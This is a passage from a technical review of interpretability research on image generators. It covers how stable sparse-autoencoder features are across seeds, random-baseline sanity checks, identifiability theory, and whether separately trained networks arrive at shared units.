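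Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. They found that the disagreement between SAEs matters less than the number of unstable features suggests. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

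In an artificial dataset with known features, SAEs trained with different seeds found the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different directions, so the unstable features were not just noise. Suppose an image generator represented hue as a circle in a plane. One SAE might learn directions for red, yellow and blue, and another might learn directions for orange, green and purple. Both would have found the plane, and neither set of colours would be more correct.

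Seed dependence could well affect image generators too, because the loss doesn't favor any one set of directions within such a plane. The SAEs for SDXL Turbo and Flux were TopK SAEs, which varied more between seeds in the language models. Xu and colleagues used one seed for each of their 150 dictionaries, and Yeung and colleagues trained one model per design, so neither study can show which features would return in a second run.

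### Dictionaries with random parts

If an SAE finds real features, it should clearly beat one that can't learn them properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two language models by restricting parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed.

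For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting concepts from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly fixed decoder also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

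"Nearly fixed" directions are less random than they sound, though. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees. If it turns that far towards a real feature at right angles to its starting point, its cosine similarity with that feature reaches 0.6, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restriction therefore rules out close matches but still allows a great deal of learning. The encoder can also learn freely, and it determines when a feature is active, which the interpretability score depends on.

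The fixed decoder, a stricter baseline, did much worse than fully trained SAEs at reconstruction and editing. Across layers, models and SAE types, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. Training therefore helps, but interpretability scores are a poor measure of how much.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. D-Scope reports a more extreme case in an image generator, where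 one dictionary explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using 1.5 percent of its entries.

Researchers have only briefly tested the random baselines on images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs by eye on CLIP, which analyses images but doesn't generate them. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Similarly, in the Flux experiment, a dictionary made of stored activation vectors scored about as well as a trained one.

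### Setting a standard for dictionaries

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, responded to the growing collection of scores by asking what a dictionary is for. They want its features to be "atomic interpretable units", the basic items of an explanation, and derive five requirements:

- Each concept has only one feature.
- The features cover all the concepts.
- Each feature stands for only one concept.
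- No feature is unused.
- Few features are active for any one input.

They applied these standards to more than 600 SAEs from language models, focusing on dominant features, those that account for a large share of the total activity. A language model read a feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It ranked them correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The gap is small, but the dominant features also had more near-duplicates. An average over the dictionary therefore somewhat overstates the quality of the features that matter most in an explanation.

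A dictionary that met all five requirements would still not be canonical in the sense of being the only one. The requirements refer to a set of concepts, and someone has to choose how fine those concepts are. In the world of coloured shapes, the six-part list meets the requirements if the concepts are colours and shapes, and the nine-part list meets them if the concepts are kinds of object such as "blue square".

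People who defend SAEs usually accept this. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest training dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores, not SAEs themselves.

Yeung and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a new one. Both described the same updates in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an invertible linear formula converts the input of one into the input of the other. The ordinary SAE explained more of the variance in the updates (58 percent against 47), while the new one explained more of the changes between updates (31 percent against 18). The choice of SAE depends on whether a researcher wants to know what a layer holds or when something entered the image.

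This defence is enough for image editing. Someone who wants a red dress in an image can use any direction that produces one, even if another seed would have given a different direction. But the defence doesn't support the claim that the generator itself computes with a "red dress" feature.

Like units, dictionary features are named after training from the images that activate them. These names can be wrong in a way specific to SAEs, because the encoder determines when a feature is active and the decoder determines what it adds. Zhang and Wang found two features in a language model that would get different names, one active for "the" and the other for possessive words such as "whose". Their directions were similar, and adding either one made the same next word more likely. In the three-entry dictionary for Generator A, someone looking at the pictures would name the first feature "tree without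 a door", but adding its direction to a scene with a door draws a tree beside the door.

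## Whether independent training arrives at the same units

Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different features in the same network. The generator's own units might also differ if researchers trained it again from new random weights. If the second network also had a unit for trees, the unit would probably reflect something about the pictures or the task. Otherwise, the tree unit might still matter a great deal in the first network, but it would be only one of several ways to do the same job.

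### When training can fix the axes

Training can settle on one set of axes only if the data, the design or the training procedure favours that set. For the random input of a GAN, there is very little to favour one. The input z is usually a list of n independent numbers from a normal distribution, with the joint density

p(z) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖z‖²/2).

This density depends only on the length of z, so rotating z to Rz leaves its distribution unchanged. A generator that draws G(z) and one that draws G(Rz) therefore produce the same pictures equally often. They can also have the same design, because if G first multiplies z by a weight matrix W, the other generator can use WR instead. The GAN's second network receives only the pictures, so its feedback doesn't favor either generator. If an input axis ages a face in one trained GAN, there is no reason to expect the same axis to do so in the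 next, unless the design treats parts of the input differently, as BigGAN's does.

A diffusion model also starts from normally distributed noise, but each number in the noise belongs to a particular pixel or to a position in a compressed version of the image. The image format fixes these axes, and they don't represent objects such as trees or doors.

Hidden units have less freedom because, with a ReLU, they can be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's output, but not rotated. So at best, two networks will have the same units in a different order and on different scales. But this only limits how a given network can be rewritten. Training could still produce a different network that makes the same pictures in another way.

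### Why independence does not settle the matter

Training may arrive at certain units because of the pictures themselves. In the world of Generators A and B, trees and doors occur independently, so a network trained to find independent quantities might recover them. Comon showed in 1994 that independent components can be recovered from weighted sums, up to their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is normally distributed. If the observations are such sums, this criterion picks out "tree" and "door" rather than the units of Generator B, which are uncorrelated but not independent.

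It no longer works when a network can combine quantities nonlinearly. For example, a third generator could have one unit for "tree" and another for "exactly one object".

| Scene | Tree | Exactly one object |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | 0 | 0 |
| Tree only | 1 | 1 |
| Door only | 0 | 1 |
| Tree and door | 1 | 0 |

Each unit is active in half the scenes, and knowing one unit's value doesn't help predict the other's. If e is the value of the second unit, the generator can compute whether to draw a door from ReLU(t − e) + ReLU(e − t). It therefore makes the same pictures as Generator A from two independent units, but has no door unit.

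Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear independent components are never unique without further restrictions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks designed to learn one variable per factor. Two or more independent factors can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the original factors, but each new variable depends on every original factor.

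We can build such a recoding from a rotation. Suppose tree height and door width are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We convert each to a normally distributed number, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. For a scene with the values (0.84, 0.50), the steps are

(0.84, 0.50) → (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71) → (0.76, 0.76).

Like the original pair, the new variables are independent and evenly spread, but growing the tree changes both of them. No test on the pictures can support the original pair over the new one, because a generator can convert the new variables back to the originals before it draws.

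Locatello and colleagues also used six methods and seven datasets to train more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. How well the numbers separated the factors seemed to depend more on the random seed and training settings than on the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem allows some recodings to be more likely than others, since the network's design or the optimiser may consistently lead training to certain solutions. But it shows that any such consistency must come from something other than the independence of the factors.

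Additional assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) uses an extra observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The factors must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in enough different ways. For n factors whose means and variances both change, the proof needs at least 2n + 1 suitable values of the variable. Prompts might play this role for a text-to-image model, but nothing guarantees that the contents of real pictures are independent given the prompt. The result also concerns the factors that produce the data, not the hidden units of every network that learns them.

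Another theory is that networks that solve harder tasks should be more alike, because fewer networks can solve such tasks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a version of this for minimal networks, which have no spare parts. If two such networks solve the same hard tasks and use a ReLU or a similar smooth function, they are related by a linear map. But a linear map can include a rotation, like the one that relates Generators A and B. According to de Varda and colleagues, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) extended the argument to single units in layers that apply a nonlinearity to each unit. Even so, the assumption of minimality fits real generators poorly, since a living-room GAN with 65 sofa units, for example, is unlikely to be minimal.

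### Generators that receive their concepts during training

Researchers can choose in advance what some of a generator's units will represent. They can reserve places for certain kinds of information, or train particular units to represent named concepts.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach. It splits the GAN's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and rewards the generator for making pictures from which another network can recover the code. If V is the usual GAN objective, the new one is

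V − λ I(c; G(z, c)),

where I measures how much information the picture contains about the code and λ sets the strength of the reward. In practice, the method maximises a lower bound on I. For handwritten digits, the researchers provided one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. The ten values mostly came to stand for the ten digits, with an error rate of 5 percent after the researchers matched each value to a digit. The continuous codes controlled slant and width.

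The researchers chose the number and type of codes in advance but didn't specify that one should control slant, so "slant" is still a post hoc label. The reward is also the same for separate slant and width codes as for an invertible mixture of the two, because the mixture contains the same information. If separate codes keep appearing, something other than the reward must be responsible, such as separate codes being easier for the network to learn.

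In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024), Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues name the concepts before training. They insert a layer into the generator with outputs for each labelled concept and extra outputs for everything else. Training penalises concept values that differ from the labels and discourages the extra outputs from overlapping with the concepts. The method works with GANs and diffusion models.

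The labels give a reason to favour generator A's axes over generator B's, which the pictures alone cannot do because both generators produce the same ones. Suppose we penalise the squared difference between the first unit and the label "tree", plus the squared difference between the second unit and the label "door". Generator A's penalty is 0 in every scene, while generator B's averages 0.59.

This shows that a generator can have units with chosen meanings, but not that an ordinary generator would develop such units by itself. A correct value also doesn't prove that the generator uses it. If the extra outputs also contain information about trees, the later layers could use those to draw the trees. An ablation would still be needed to check this, but it would test a meaning that the researchers had chosen before training.

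### Finding the same unit in different networks

For ordinary generators, researchers have to look for agreement after training. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether the units of two separately trained recognition networks could be matched one to one by reordering them. It also tried to predict each unit from a few units of the other network, and to match clusters of units. Some clusters were quite similar, which suggests that networks can share a small group of dimensions without sharing the axes inside it.

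*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) brought generators into the comparison. The name refers to the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in three scripts. The study included three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five recognition networks that had learned from class labels, captions or images alone. It looked for matching units as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 pictures with a GAN and record the activity maps of all its units.
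2. Show the pictures to a recognition network and record its activity maps too.
3. Enlarge the coarser map in each pair so that both have the same grid.
4. Correlate every GAN unit with every unit of the other network, across all pictures and locations.
5. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.

For units u and v, with means ū and v̄ and standard deviations σ_u and σ_v over N locations, the correlation is

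ρ(u, v) = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / (N σ_u σ_v).

Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale. Because the comparison covers units from all layers, matching units can be at different depths. To find units shared by several networks, the researchers kept the GAN units that had a match in every recognition network. They then matched the GAN's units with each other to group near-duplicates.

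The method typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset. Some were objects and parts, such as a fish, a hand or a nose, while others were outlines, shading or skin tone. It needs no segmentation labels, so it can find a shared unit that has no ordinary name. It can also help correct a unit's name. One shared unit was active on red hats, but pictures made to reproduce its activity showed that it responded to the colour rather than to hats.

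The matches also helped StyleGAN-XL reproduce photographs. The researchers searched for an input z that made the picture look right and also made the GAN's shared units behave like their partners in the recognition networks. Adding the second requirement raised the score on a standard measure of how closely the pixels agree from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The matches therefore contain useful information about the picture. Matched directions might contain the same information, but the study didn't test them.

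The researchers also removed objects, such as the food on a plate, by searching for a new z that reduced one or two units' activity, since changing the units directly caused visible artifacts in large, diverse GANs. This is weaker causal evidence than ablation. Even if a unit is only correlated with food and doesn't cause it, searching for an image in which the unit is inactive may still find one without food.

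Correlation can also pick up an object's usual surroundings. In one picture of a dog, matching units in StyleGAN-XL and a recognition network were active where the tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible. Two networks may have learned the same association between mouths and tongues, so finding the unit in both doesn't show that its name is right.

The study could not match two GANs directly because it had no way to make them generate the same pictures. It could only link them through a recognition network, and such indirect matches can mislead. Generator A's tree unit and door unit each have a correlation of 0.71 with the second unit of Generator B. If we compared them only through B's unit, we might think they represented the same thing, even though they are independent of each other.

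*Rosetta Neurons* shows that some GAN units closely resemble units in networks trained for very different tasks. That would be surprising if units were arbitrary mixtures, but we can't infer from it how many units would reappear if someone trained the same GAN twice. The method also failed on a diffusion model. The researchers suspected that the noisy image entering each step influences the result more than any single unit does, so that the units mainly enhance or edit what is already there.

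### Shared units in larger diffusion models

Diffusion models that make a picture in one step avoid this difficulty. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues matched units in one-step diffusion transformers with units in recognition networks. They used three families of each, with Sana and Flux.2 among the generators. For each pairing of a generator with a recognition network, the generator made 50,000 pictures. The researchers compared units in the MLP layers just after the nonlinearity, and kept only pairs in which each unit was the other's closest match.

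The networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and from 40,000 to 600,000 of these units. Larger networks had more shared units, but the number grew more slowly than the networks did. If N is the number of units, the number of shared units R follows

R = cNᵅ,

with an exponent α between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families compared. The constant c also depends on the families. The curves fit very well, with an R² of about 0.99, although each rests on only a few network sizes.

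A network with 600,000 units is 15 times as large as one with 40,000. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of shared units grows by a factor of 15^0.6 ≈ 5.1, so their share of all units falls to 5.1/15, or about a third, of its earlier value. With an exponent of 0.5 it falls to about a quarter, and with 0.7 to a little under half.

Two controls show that the matches aren't just a result of searching through so many units. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with network size. When the researchers shuffled the locations in one trained network's records, so that the units' responses no longer lined up on the same parts of the same pictures, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained. They also tested whether using generated pictures affected the results by comparing two recognition networks on real and generated images. The generated images produced about 93 percent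 as many matches as the real ones, and most of the pairs were the same.

The DINOv3 family of recognition models did not follow the pattern. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this changes how features are arranged among the units. If so, the number of shared units depends on the training method as well as on the visual world.

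#### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model in which features compete for units. The usefulness of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. A network in superposition gives the most useful features fairly clean units and spreads the rest across mixtures, which differ from network to network.

Let s be the strength of a feature in its cleanest unit, divided by the strength of everything else in that unit, with both measured as variance. If two networks have the values s and s′ for the same feature, and everything else is unrelated between them, the correlation between the two units is

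1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)).

The correlation is 0.9 if the feature is nine times as strong as the rest in both units, but 0.5 if it is only as strong as the rest, so only fairly clean units are easy to match. The researchers calculate that when a limited amount of "cleanness" is divided among the features in the best way, the number of matchable units grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

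The model also predicts that shared units become more selective in larger networks while the others become more mixed. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each unit most, with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. As networks grew, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more often for shared units and less often for the others. This held for diffusion models and two families of recognition network.

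These judgements rely on the strongest responses, which can make a unit look cleaner than it is. As a check, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a unit. It was right 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But the active pictures came from just below the top 20 and the inactive ones from the bottom half, so the test is weak evidence about moderate responses. A second measure, based on how strongly a unit's values concentrate in rare extremes, showed a similar trend in language models and one family of recognition networks.

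#### Training the same network twice

For the diffusion models, "shared" means that a unit in a generator matches one in a recognition network. Only the study's language models allow a comparison between two training runs with the same design and different seeds:

| Model parameters | Units compared | Shared before training | Shared after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
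| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Separate training runs clearly produce some shared units, but most units in these models have no mutual partner in the other run. The count of pairs may understate the agreement, since each unit can belong to only one pair. If one network has ten sofa units and another has one, at most one of the ten can be paired with it.

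More training does not always produce more agreement either. After 1,000 training steps, the largest pair had 9,770 shared units, but the number fell to 3,787 by step 10,000, then rose again and settled at a little over 5,000.

Switching off 2,672 units that a 160-million-parameter model shared with GPT-2 harmed the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of other units from the same layers. The researchers did not report the same test for image generators, so we don't know whether a generator's shared units are also unusually important for the pictures it makes.

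### Two networks with similar information and different units

Stitching tests agreement between whole layers instead of counting matching units. Researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small adapter. If the combined network works well, the second half can use what the first half produces. The kind of adapter it needs shows how the two networks' axes differ.

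Suppose we connect Generator A's units directly to the last step of Generator B. For a scene with only a door, A's units are (0, 1), so B's last step draws 0.71 of a tree and 0.71 of a door. An adapter that rotates by 45 degrees can fix all the scenes, because both generators have the same information, but reordering the units or changing their scales can't fix them all.

Godfrey and colleagues tried both kinds of adapter on 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, trained with different seeds to classify photographs. The networks were about 91 percent accurate. An adapter that could only reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers reduced accuracy by less than about 10 percent at most layers. Adapters that could mix the units freely did significantly better. The units of the two networks in a pair therefore had a good deal in common, but they were not the same units in a different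 order.

Brown and colleagues asked whether wider networks come closer to sharing one set of units. For each pair of trained classifiers, they reordered one network's units to get the highest total agreement with the other's. The average agreement hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. For all but the narrowest networks, average agreement was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones.

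Tests that average two networks' weights overstate how well their units agree, which explains why they seem to show more convergence than other evidence. If researchers reorder the units of two wide networks and average their weights, the combined network can work almost as well as the originals, which suggests that the units match. But averaging also works better in wider networks when nobody reorders the units, and even when one of the two networks has random weights. Wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as a kind of noise.

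The axes still matter within each network. When Brown and colleagues ran a rotation and retraining test like the one by Godfrey and colleagues, accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

Units in the later layers of two networks became much more similar when the second network started with the first two blocks of the first and kept them frozen, even though its later layers started from new random weights. This occurred in both a convolutional network and a transformer. Matching units are therefore weaker evidence of a natural basis when the networks share a starting model. SDXL Turbo, for instance, derives from Stable Diffusion XL, so it is less surprising that dictionaries from one also work in the other.

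### Rotating one network before matching

Trained and untrained networks differ both in the information they represent and in how they arrange it across units. To isolate the arrangement, we can apply a random rotation to the units of one trained network and match them to the other network's units again. If agreement falls, the original axes must have been closer to the other network's axes than random ones are.

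Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, did this with image classifiers. They needed a score that could compare layers of different sizes without simply favouring large ones. Suppose two small networks have nothing in common, and a third contains copies of all their units. If each unit may choose its best partner, both small networks match the large one perfectly, which makes them seem related. Khosla and Williams instead give every network the same total weight and divide it equally among its units. The score is

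max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that connects unit i of one network with unit j of the other. Every unit has to use exactly its own share. In the example, each small network now matches only half of the large one and scores 0.5. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. Generator A scores 1 with a copy of itself and 0.71 with Generator B.

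For classifiers with different seeds, designs or training images, the score was highest with the original axes, and rotating one network further gradually lowered it. This held in both early and late layers. The networks' axes therefore agreed better than chance, and the comparison didn't require anyone to name the units.

Brown and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but the two studies use different baselines. Two untrained networks can correlate fairly strongly if their activity varies in simple ways, and the correlation might be just as high after a rotation. Training can lower the overall correlation and still make it higher along the original axes than along rotated ones.

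Language models provide some support for this explanation. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from different seeds, in five sizes and at 29 points during training, and measured how much better the original axes matched than rotated ones. Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it had risen to 0.014, with an increase at every size. The tendency to share axes therefore developed mostly during training, though it remained small.

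Image networks may agree more closely than language models do. De Varda and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues found the original axes of convolutional networks much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. However, the convolutional networks were recognition networks, and a generator may have different constraints.

The Rosetta studies matched generators without a rotated control, and a rotation can leave the number of matches unchanged. Suppose we compare Generator A with a copy whose axes are turned by 40 degrees. The tree unit has a correlation of 0.77 with the first rotated axis and 0.64 with the second, and the door unit has correlations of −0.64 and 0.77. Each original unit and its closest rotated axis are still each other's best match, so the method finds two shared units out of two, as it does without a rotation. Only the correlations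 of the matched pairs change, falling from 1 to 0.77.

A rotation test for the diffusion transformers could reuse the saved activity from the 50,000 pictures. Researchers would put the generator's units on the same scale, rotate them within each layer, leave the recognition network unchanged and repeat the matching. They would need to report the strength of the matches as well as their number. Unlike shuffling the pictures, which destroys the information the two networks share, this rotation would preserve that information and change only the axes. If the original units had more and stronger matches than the rotated units did across many random rotations, the two networks would share axes as well as information.

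The same test could compare two generators trained from different seeds. This is easier with multi-step diffusion models than with GANs, because diffusion models take a noisy picture as input. Researchers could add the same noise to the same photograph, give it to both models at the same denoising step and compare their units. A unit that appeared across many seeds, with a much higher correlation than any rotated axis, would be unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Ablating it in each generator would show whether it has the same effect on the image.
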